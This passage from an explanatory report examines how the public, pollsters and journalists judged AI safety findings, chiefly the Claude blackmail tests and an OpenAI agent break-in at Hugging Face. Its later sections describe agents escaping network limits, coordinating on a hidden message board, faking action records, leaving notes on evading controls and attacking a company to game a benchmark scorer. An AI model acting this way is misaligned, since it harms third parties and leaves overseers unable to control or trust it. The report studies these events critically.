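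These people leaned heavily towards belief, while many of the people who judged news headlines leaned towards doubt. This may be partly because the first group was reading scientific papers, in the authors' own words, and had no reason to suspect a trick. People may trust an AI safety finding to quite different degrees depending on whether it reaches them as a scientific paper, a company announcement or a social media post.

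### Predicting the results of AI research

Recent tests suggest that experts still find AI research hard to predict. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test that asked researchers which of two research ideas had worked better, for 45 pairs of ideas. Five researchers judged the pairs in each of five topics, including alignment, and most had published on their topic. The majority choice was right for 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as guessing. With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 64%, so they may have had some skill. An AI system trained for the task got 64.4%.

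Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, studied emergent misalignment more directly, but only AI models made the forecasts. For each question, they predicted whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would make a type of misbehaviour, such as deception, clearly more common. The researchers then compared the forecasts with what happened when they trained the models.

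Leading models did poorly when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast. On a set of questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Fable 5 51.0%. These models came out long after the discovery of emergent misalignment, and their training data very probably covered it, but that was evidently not enough for them to predict when narrow training would have broad effects.

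Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the problem into parts. An AI system rated how strongly and how broadly the dataset would push a model towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined those ratings with how common the misbehaviour in question had been in earlier tests and how often the model already showed it. The method was right 69.7% of the time. The formula relied mostly on how strongly the dataset encouraged misbehaviour of any kind, which matches the main lesson of the insecure-code experiment.

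The misbehaviour became clearly more common in about 22% of the test cases. Some of the datasets were harmless by design, so this is not the rate for harmful training alone. A forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right about 78% of the time but would have missed every case in which training made a model worse.

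## What opinion surveys show about belief in AI danger

In prediction tests, people consider one experiment at a time, whereas opinion pollsters usually ask about AI in general. The surveys discussed here, all from the United States, show a great deal of worry about AI. This rules out the simple explanation that people dismiss AI safety findings because they think AI is harmless.

### How worried Americans are

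Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 73% were concerned (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"), while 25% had little or no concern.

The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September for a poll published by Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

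The word "could" matters here. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which only 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. The two polls don't necessarily conflict, because a person who puts the chance at one in ten could honestly call extinction both a moderate risk and unlikely.

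Much of this worry may have little to do with AI systems acting on their own, the danger in the blackmail tests and the Hugging Face attack. When Quinnipiac's pollsters asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

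Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September, 64% held this view, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February found almost the same share, 63%, who thought it too fast (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

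OpenAI admitted between those two surveys that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, as *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported on 22 July. There is no sign in the polls that the news made more people think AI was moving too fast, but the two surveys came from different organisations and asked different questions, so they make a poor before-and-after comparison. Quinnipiac's polls allow a better one, because respondents were asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. This doesn't mean people disbelieved the news, since some may not have heard it and others may have believed it without expecting it to affect their daily lives.

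### Distrust of the companies

The public's low trust in AI companies fits better with the idea that people dismiss the companies' findings. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% answered "not so much", and 24% had some or a lot. About six in ten adults told Pew they were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that nearly three in four respondents to a September Reuters/Ipsos poll said technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm.

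Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. The question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so it is a less direct measure of how people regard a report from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Distrust can also make a finding easier to believe. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless would expect their agents to break into other firms' computers, and would readily believe a report that this had happened. Someone who thinks the companies exaggerate to sell their products has a reason to doubt the same report. Both would say they had no trust in AI leaders, so the survey questions about trust don't distinguish between them.

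One question in the Politico poll comes closer to separating them. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought such warnings were marketing. This doesn't establish Landymore's conclusion that the public is by and large "buying what AI leaders are saying", because a person can think a company's leader is sincere but wrong. The question also concerned predictions of extinction, which people may judge differently from a company's account of a test it has run.

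The YouGov survey on doubtful online content is weaker evidence of disbelief than its headline suggests. According to GovTech, six times as many people assumed such content was fake as assumed it was real, but the shares were only 12% and 2%. Just over half said they would check other sources, and nearly a quarter would ignore the content. The survey was also about whether AI had made the content, not whether its claims were true.

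### Why worry is not belief in a finding

Many people both fear AI and distrust AI leaders. In Quinnipiac's survey, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least 47% must have been in both groups (73 + 74 − 100). These respondents could believe without contradiction that AI may one day kill everyone and that Anthropic staged its blackmail test to attract investors, because the fear is about future systems and the suspicion is about a company's motives today.

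People can also fear AI for reasons that have nothing to do with research. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said "people relate to that". Someone whose fear comes from films may believe the false story of the drone that killed its operator as easily as a true finding, because both match what they already fear.

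Suppose worried people accept 80% of true findings and 80% of false ones, while unworried people accept 40% of each. Neither group can tell true findings from false ones, and they differ only in response bias. But a pollster who asked only about true findings would see that worried people believed twice as many, and might wrongly conclude that the worried group was better informed.

Some widely held views about AI would make particular findings hard to accept, however worried a person is about AI in general. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 41.5% of 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025 at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". People who take this literally have a reason to doubt that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when nobody had told them to. They can still be very worried about AI,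 because humans might tell it to do terrible things. Others who agreed may have meant only that people build and start these systems, which is compatible with every finding described so far.

### Polls that come close to asking about a finding

No published poll appears to have asked whether people have heard of or believe a specific safety finding, such as the blackmail tests, a particular model resisting shutdown, or the July 2026 break-in. There are therefore no figures for how many people believe these findings or are unsure about them.

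Timing explains part of this gap. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions, but these come from studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, before all the main findings discussed here except the TaskRabbit test. The latest survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with 1,320 adults, ended on 19 July, three days before Cameron's article. But Anthropic published the blackmail tests more than a year before the newest polls, so timing can't explain why pollsters have not asked about them.

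Pollsters sometimes mention findings without asking whether people believe them. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours AI regulation, presents models "deceiving evaluators and resisting shutdown in controlled tests" as one side's argument in a policy debate. None of the first 30 questions in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, asks whether such things have happened. Quinnipiac's release likewise opens with recent warnings about rogue AI agents, but the main question about danger concerns future systems.

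The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) contains the closest thing to a question about belief. The institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults on its behalf about 16 things that AI might be able to do. For each one, people could answer that AI already can do it, that it will within some number of years, that it never will, or that they were not sure. Just under half correctly judged whether AI can deceive humans, and fewer correctly judged whether it can take actions to avoid being shut down.

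The other half included people who were not sure and people who expected AI to become deceptive within a few years, so we cannot conclude that this half disbelieved reports of deception. The people who answered "already can" did not necessarily believe any particular report. They may have been thinking of a chatbot that once gave them a false answer, or of a film.

The survey included some abilities that the institute thought AI lacked, such as feeling genuine emotions and running a successful company. These items worked roughly as foils, but the institute combined all 16 answers into a single knowledge score, which doesn't show whether someone's mistakes came from believing too much or too little. Whether an AI could have genuine emotions is a disputed philosophical question, so a respondent marked wrong on that item had not necessarily made a factual error.

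Among people with high knowledge scores, 79% called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. This might mean that learning about AI makes people more concerned. But people also earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and resist shutdown, so a worried guesser would have scored better on those items than a relaxed one.

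The institute found that people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI tended to have similar views to low scorers. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) also describes a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know. In August 2026, 59% of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. The researchers compared such claims with how well people judged whether 12 statements were accurate. The same format would work for testing whether people believe safety findings.

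Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The most successful message included an account of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment and hacking others. Because the researchers presented the event as fact, the reactions show that the account was persuasive, but not how many participants had already heard of the event or would have believed it if they had come across it online.

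### How a question can create belief

Some people tend to agree with any statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The effect is strongest when the statement also presents a claim as fact. One statement in the AIPI poll begins with the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI systems, then adds that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Respondents who doubt the risk but want Congress to be careful have no answer that expresses both views. The table compares this item with others from the same poll.

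| Subject | How the pollsters put it | In favour | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | One-sided statement | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | One-sided statement | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| A guaranteed "off switch" | One-sided statement | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| Government safety testing | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 23% | 18% |
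| Formal safety review before release | Arguments from both sides | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Shared international safety standards | Arguments from both sides | 55% | 26% | 19% |

People may like off switches more than international agreements, so we can't attribute the whole difference to wording. But when people read an argument against a proposal, more opposed it and more were unsure. A pollster who asked people to agree or disagree that "AI models have blackmailed people in tests" would probably overstate belief for the same reason. To measure the effect, the pollster could give half the sample the opposite statement. If 70% agreed that it had happened and 50% of the other half agreed that it had not, the wording would have influenced at least 20% of answers.

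The answer options also affect the results. In Gallup's survey, 39% said AI does more harm than good, 9% said it does more good than harm, and 52% chose the middle option, equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac reports no middle option for its similar question about daily life, where 53% chose harm and 34% chose good. A question about whether a finding is true therefore needs a "not sure" option. If 40% of respondents have never heard of the blackmail tests and must answer true or false, and half of them guess "true", their guesses add 20 percentage points to the apparent share of believers.

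People also claim to have heard of things they have not. To check for this, researchers at Caltech asked people which technology companies they had heard of and put a fictional company on the list with ten real ones. A similar check would work for events. Suppose 45% of respondents said they had heard of the July break-in and 20% said they had heard of an invented one. If k is the share who had really heard of the break-in, and 20% of everyone else claimed to have done so, then

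k + 0.20 × (1 − k) = 0.45

which gives a k of about 31%. The correction works only if the invented event sounds as familiar as the real one. If it sounded less familiar, fewer people would falsely claim to know it, and the pollster would still overestimate how many had heard of the real event.

Insincere answers distort results most when few people hold the belief. If 1% of people believe a false story and 5% of the sample say yes to everything as a joke or to finish quickly, the story will appear to have about 6% support. AIPI tried to limit this by accounting for whether respondents passed attention checks. Those checks don't catch someone who reads carefully, knows the blackmail tests took place and answers "fake" to show contempt for AI companies.

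It is harder to tell whether the most alarming answers are sincere. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI likely, but nearly all of them (25% of all voters) did not rank AI among their two most important issues. Some may not have meant what they said. Others may have felt as Theusch did when he said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

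Pollsters who name a finding also tell people about it. Someone who first learns of the break-in from a survey may give a more worried answer to the next question, so pollsters should ask about general worry first. They would also need a new sample each time they repeated the poll, since earlier participants might recognise the break-in only from the previous questionnaire.

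## How journalists reported the blackmail tests and the Hugging Face break-in

Pollsters have not asked whether people believe particular AI safety findings, but journalists and commentators have published reactions to several of them. A selection of these articles can show what people doubted, but not how common disbelief is, because it is not a random sample and people with strong views are the most likely to publish. A critic may think that an event never happened, that a company staged it for publicity, that the test forced the behaviour, or that the finding matters little.

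### The blackmail tests in the press

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, headlines said the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Goldman (2025) quoted these phrases in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, a newsletter for Fortune. The phrases leave out that the company and the engineer in the test were fictional. Goldman explained the set-up and argued that frightening headlines do little good if people start to wonder whether every chatbot is plotting against them. But she found the details disconcerting, did not dismiss the finding in any of the four ways, and wanted AI companies to publish more such results, with more context.

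A month later, the news agency AFP distributed *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (Urbain, 2025), which Fortune also published. The article began with Claude blackmailing an engineer "under threat of being unplugged", and the photo caption repeated this almost word for word. Urbain didn't explain until the tenth paragraph that such behaviour appeared when researchers put models through extreme scenarios, and he never mentioned that the engineer did not exist. Fortune's full headline was more careful than the opening, ending with "during stress-testing scenarios".

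Taken literally, Urbain's opening misreports a true finding. A reader who doubted that any real engineer had received a threat would have been right. But on learning that the engineer was fictional, the same reader might wrongly decide that the researchers had also made up the model's behaviour.

Urbain also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who insisted, "We're not making anything up." Hobbhahn was talking about deceptive behaviour in general, not only the blackmail test. His assurance addresses the suspicion that the results never happened, but not the objection that the tests forced them. Some people who suspect a publicity stunt would also remain unconvinced, because AI companies hire Apollo to test their models. Hobbhahn gave better support for his claim by citing ordinary users' reports that models had lied to them and made up evidence. Those reports are hard to reconcile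 with Urbain's statement that the behaviour appeared only in stress tests, and Urbain did not explain the difference.

Other coverage objected to the test itself. Fox Business quoted the expert who called the study irresponsible, and another Fortune article called the test highly engineered, implying that it forced the behaviour. Depending on the article, someone who read only Fortune could have concluded that Claude had blackmailed a real engineer, or a fictional one in an exercise that left it hardly any other option.

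Goldman also described the reaction to a different test in the same system card, in which Claude alerted the authorities that someone was using it unethically. Many people on social media attacked Anthropic for revealing this, and some pointed out that it made users distrust both the model and the company. These critics evidently believed the result, since they would have had no reason to worry about being reported if the whistleblowing were invented.

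Goldman feared that other companies would respond to the backlash by publishing less. Her examples were OpenAI, which had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google, which had published a thin one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Both companies were already holding back before the backlash, so it can't have been the cause.

### How the break-in became public

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken into its servers over a weekend and stolen passwords and other credentials. The company did not know who was running the system or which model it used, and had reported the attack to law enforcement. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's staff first tried to study the attack with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters could not tell a victim analysing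 an attack from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves.

Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from hacking so that it could see their full abilities. It had allowed them to use the internet only to install software, but they found a way around this restriction.

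The order of these announcements is evidence that the break-in was not staged. To fake it, OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face to publish a false report and take it to law enforcement before anyone had mentioned OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agent's attack only after someone had notified the FBI. In an August interview for CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented."

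Many journalists compared the story to fiction. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) sounded like a film, and the article began by calling the event something "once seen only in science fiction". Newport (2026) received more emails about the incident than about any other recent AI story he could remember. His article, *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*, cites the Wall Street Journal, which called the attack "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares", and the Associated Press, which joked that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, had warned everyone. Reporters were therefore making the same comparison that leads some readers to distrust such stories.

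Other early articles were calmer. Fortune (2026) reported on 22 July that experts thought the break-in was far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers fear. The same experts still saw it as a reason for concern, although their comparison could be retold as a claim that the break-in matters little.

### Suspicions of a publicity stunt

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argued in the Guardian on 24 July that OpenAI had a habit of advertising its models by calling them dangerous. In February 2019 it had described GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous to release, and it later secured a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Wilkins (2026) took up Thickstun's argument on 27 July in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, an article on the technology site Futurism. Wilkins accused OpenAI of using scare tactics and wrote that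 it "remains to be seen" whether the company's story would stand up.

The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker than it looks, because in 2026 another company had already found the damage. In 2019 OpenAI was predicting what people might do with a model, and outsiders had only OpenAI's word that it was dangerous.

NBC News reported that the hack had divided security experts. Several people interviewed for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* accepted that the break-in had happened but objected to how OpenAI had announced it. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He thought the real story was that OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards, run them in a badly sealed environment and failed to watch them closely enough to stop them. Heather Ceylan, the chief information security officer at the software company Box,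 thought the account made both OpenAI and Hugging Face look too good. OpenAI could show off a frightening ability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face could promote open collaboration.

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", according to The National (2026). OpenAI had described a partnership with Hugging Face, but by Gebru's account, Hugging Face had caught someone breaking in and then found out that it was OpenAI. She suspected publicity but did not dismiss the finding, and she thought the announcement made the incident sound less serious than it was. A writer on the blog of the security company Kudelski Security similarly thought that OpenAI's write-up read like marketing, but added, "I’m not claiming this was a stunt", and said that the lack of detail encouraged speculation.

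The Italian news site Startmag reported that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the journalist Luca De Biase suspected OpenAI of not telling the media the whole truth. The site added that the event looked to some observers like an experiment with the brakes deliberately loosened.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, got blunter reactions when he posted on Bluesky about a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes explaining how later agents could escape the company's controls. His article *A big week for AI denialism* quotes some of the replies, including one from a user named Coffee Indiana, who called the story "basically a marketing pitch". Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, answered that this would be strange marketing, since OpenAI had lost control of its models for days and law enforcement had become involved.

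Two other groups of sceptics mainly disputed how independently the models had acted. In an Associated Press story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) ran on 22 July, an expert named Cools said that humans had decided to switch off safeguards and that the AI had followed its prompt. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, made much the same point in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. The table sorts these statements by kind of dismissal.

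| Who | Main point | Kind of dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Thickstun | OpenAI attracts investors by calling its models dangerous | Publicity |
| Wilkins | OpenAI is using scare tactics, and its story may not stand up | Publicity, with some doubt that it happened as told |
| Coffee Indiana, on Bluesky | The story is a marketing pitch | Publicity |
| Floridi and De Biase | OpenAI did not tell the media everything | Publicity |
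| Cools | People switched off the safeguards, and the AI followed its prompt | The test forced it |
| Woodward | The model did what its testers asked, by cheating | The test forced it |
| Archer, on Bluesky | The only intent came from the prompt | The test forced it |
| Geoff, on Bluesky | The model is not sentient and learned from hacker stories | It matters little |
| Hutchins | The announcement was PR, and OpenAI was reckless | None |
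| Ceylan | The announcement flattered both companies | None |
| Gebru | The announcement played down what OpenAI had done | None |

Nobody in the table flatly denied the break-in. Wilkins came closest, but he was writing a month before OpenAI published a detailed account. The Vibes also ran a commentary that called the event an "alleged" leak but then treated the models' actions as fact. Newton's word "denialism" is therefore too broad for most of his examples. Archer and Geoff disagreed with him about what the attack meant, but both might have answered correctly if asked only whether it had happened.

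The table does not show how common each reaction was. Gebru's post received more than 1,300 likes, but that doesn't show how many readers agreed with her, let alone how many thought the attack was real.

### What the August reports added

Two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, described the attack at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August. Fortune (2026) reported that they traced it to 7 May, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day.

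OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the agents communicated. OpenAI let them install software through an internal service called Artifactory, and in May they began leaving messages there. Staff unknowingly wiped this message board when they rebuilt Artifactory after a failure in early July, but by 8 July agents had found a new way to post. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. The next day, agents used two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to steal more credentials and run their own commands.

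METR and Redwood's investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Greenblatt also found that at least 96 agents had faked part of the record of their actions, although all the fakes the investigators noticed were small trials.

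#### The corrected motive

In July, OpenAI said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, and most journalists repeated this. Willison, for example, wrote that the model wanted to cheat "by stealing the answers". The investigators found that OpenAI's explanation was mostly wrong.

In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw the agent is supposed to use does not allow a break-in. Within hours of starting the message board, agents with impossible tasks had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag without breaking into anything.

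The agents had concluded from ExploitGym's published paper that the automatic scorer would check the record of their actions as well as the flag, and would fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked and how to fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents had obtained their flags.

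OpenAI's August account still lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. It also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. The two reports differ more in emphasis than in the events they describe, and in both the agents were reward hacking. A reader who doubted in July that AI agents would break into a company to steal answers was largely right about the motive, but would have been wrong to conclude from this that the break-in didn't happen.

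Some newspapers reported the new findings with small errors. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gave the right number of agents and explained that they were trying to get past the test. But it described a direct attack lasting six days, which is how long the investigators tracked the message board. In Greenblatt's timeline, agents found the credentials on 10 July and made their last meaningful attack on 13 July.

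#### What the investigators could not examine

METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. They did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the agents had done, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. They also did not cover how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own computers after 13 July.

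The investigation had other limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they state that, apart from the removals they marked, it cut nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that, while editing, they had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

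A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for setting restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that US accident investigators get after a plane crash. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens found the companies' explanations plausible but said that the public could not fully verify them or know whether anything was missing. This doubt about completeness is compatible with believing everything the investigators confirmed.

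Evidence of the break-in no longer comes only from OpenAI. Hugging Face reported it independently, and outside investigators traced it through the agents' messages and transcripts. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security company CrowdStrike also helped check the main findings, though OpenAI had hired it to do so.

### Similar incidents at other developers

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their targets were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had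 also entered other companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

In September, OpenAI reported that its agents had also got into outside databases, including some belonging to the Australian and US governments, after failing to complete their tasks (Higgins, 2026, *There are no “rogue” AI agents*).

These cases make it much harder to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's invention, since OpenAI's rivals had little to gain from supporting a false story. They are less useful for judging how AI agents behave in ordinary work, because most happened while companies were testing the models' hacking skills.

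Miers (2026), who looked into the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, thought a story about rogue AI suited the companies better because the truth was embarrassing. She blamed engineers for rushing and setting up their test environments badly, and compared the agents to a robot dog nudging open a door that was already ajar. This version of the complaint that the test forced the behaviour fits Anthropic's configuration error well, but it fits the Hugging Face attack only partly. Anyone could have found the exposed credentials that the agents started with, but even Hugging Face didn't know about the flaws the agents used next. Miers herself thought it significant that AI can now find and combine such weaknesses faster than human hackers.

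### AI "civilizations"

Some people who accepted the August reports claimed more than the reports contained. In the most popular example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that "3 consecutive secret AI civilizations" had arisen at OpenAI and that the last had taken over part of the company. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the opening of Patel's account along with several objections to it.

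The events behind Patel's account are real. Agents built a message board, lost it when staff rebuilt Artifactory, and built another. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which is presumably what Patel meant by taking over part of the company. But his wording is misleading. "Civilization" suggests an independent society, when the agents were temporary programs exchanging tips on how to cheat in a test.

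The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected mainly to the feelings that Patel attributed to the agents. Patel had written that being stuck probably felt to the agents like a week of banging their heads against a wall, and that many of them "died trying". Seth replied that the agents do not experience time or anything else, and cannot die because they were never alive. He argued that such language draws attention away from OpenAI's poor containment, makes it harder to understand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages people to demand rights for software.

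Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, agreed with Seth. Both took the break-in seriously. Seth accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things". Marcus had already written in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the attack should be a wake-up call, and he wanted the industry to slow down or pause. Anyone who saw only their attacks on Patel could easily have thought they considered the incident invented or unimportant.

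Others stressed how ordinary the technology was. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, explains that an agent is a fairly simple program running in a loop. It prompts a language model for the next step, carries out that step and adds the result to the next prompt. The investor Jared Kubin, whom Marcus quotes, noted that the supposed civilizations communicated through text files and folder names on a shared drive. This is a useful corrective to Patel's account, but a simple mechanism can have serious effects. Hundreds of agents used those files and folder names to organise an attack on a real company.

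Seth's own claim that agents do what their code tells them to do, as water runs downhill, is also open to question, because no programmer at OpenAI wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face. The behaviour came from training, which OpenAI found had rewarded the research model for some complex forms of cheating. Greenblatt uses mental language too, reporting that agents "realized" the attack was out of scope and "believed" it would help the group. The reports contain good evidence about the agents' reasoning but none about feelings. Such words can be shorthand for the agents' written reasoning and what they did next, without implying that they felt anything.

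### Human decisions and the word "rogue"

On 11 September, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an analysis arguing that human decisions, not rogue AI, had led to the break-in. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, cites the analysis to support his argument that journalists had accepted the AI industry's version of events too readily. He also quotes the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who worried that people build and deploy AI systems and then blame them.

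A lot of evidence supports this view, much of it from OpenAI. The company chose to test the models without their usual filters and gave them tasks they could not complete honestly. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had not been solved by any of its models before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI's staff also missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled the July failure did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another warning on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity and responders traced it to agents using a message board. The staff on duty decided the test could continue.

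Most of these details became public only on 26 August. Critics such as Cools and Hutchins had blamed human decisions in July, with much less information, and the later reports largely supported them. Their view explains the break-in, and it becomes a dismissal only when someone uses it to argue that the agents' behaviour was unremarkable.

Higgins goes further than the evidence allows. He puts "hacking" in quotation marks and says the agents coordinated because people had told them to. OpenAI had trained some models to work together on shared tasks, which may have encouraged the behaviour, but it meant to keep these agents apart. Their instructions also limited them to exploiting one specific flaw in one target program. Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task and that attacking it was probably unauthorised, then carried on.

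Higgins is right that the restrictions were inadequate, but that does not mean the restricted actions were allowed. Newton argued more convincingly, in his answer to the Bluesky users, that the companies can be responsible for what their models do even though they do not fully control them.

People still disagree about how to describe the agents' independence, partly because they use "rogue" in different senses. The following three descriptions are compatible with the same account of the attack. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that the system had carried out the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". He meant that nobody had directed its steps, which the August reports support. Hobbhahn told Scientific American that the agent was rogue in the sense that it had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, and the instructions support this.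 When Woodward said it had "not gone rogue", he meant that it was still pursuing its assigned task, which is also broadly true, since the agents were trying to pass a test.

They might still disagree about the agents that stopped working on their own tasks. Greenblatt describes agents that risked failing so that others could learn how to cheat, sometimes after another agent had pressured them. Someone who thinks like Woodward could call this a roundabout way of pursuing the original goal, because the agents had been stuck on impossible tasks. Someone else could argue that the group had given them a new goal, and OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one cause of the incident. The transcripts show what the agents did and wrote, but that isn't enough to decide which description is better.

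Headlines about this dispute can mislead people who read no further. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* confirms the break-in in its title and disputes only the word "rogue". A reader scrolling past might notice the "No" and remember the story as debunked.

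## How policymakers judge AI safety research

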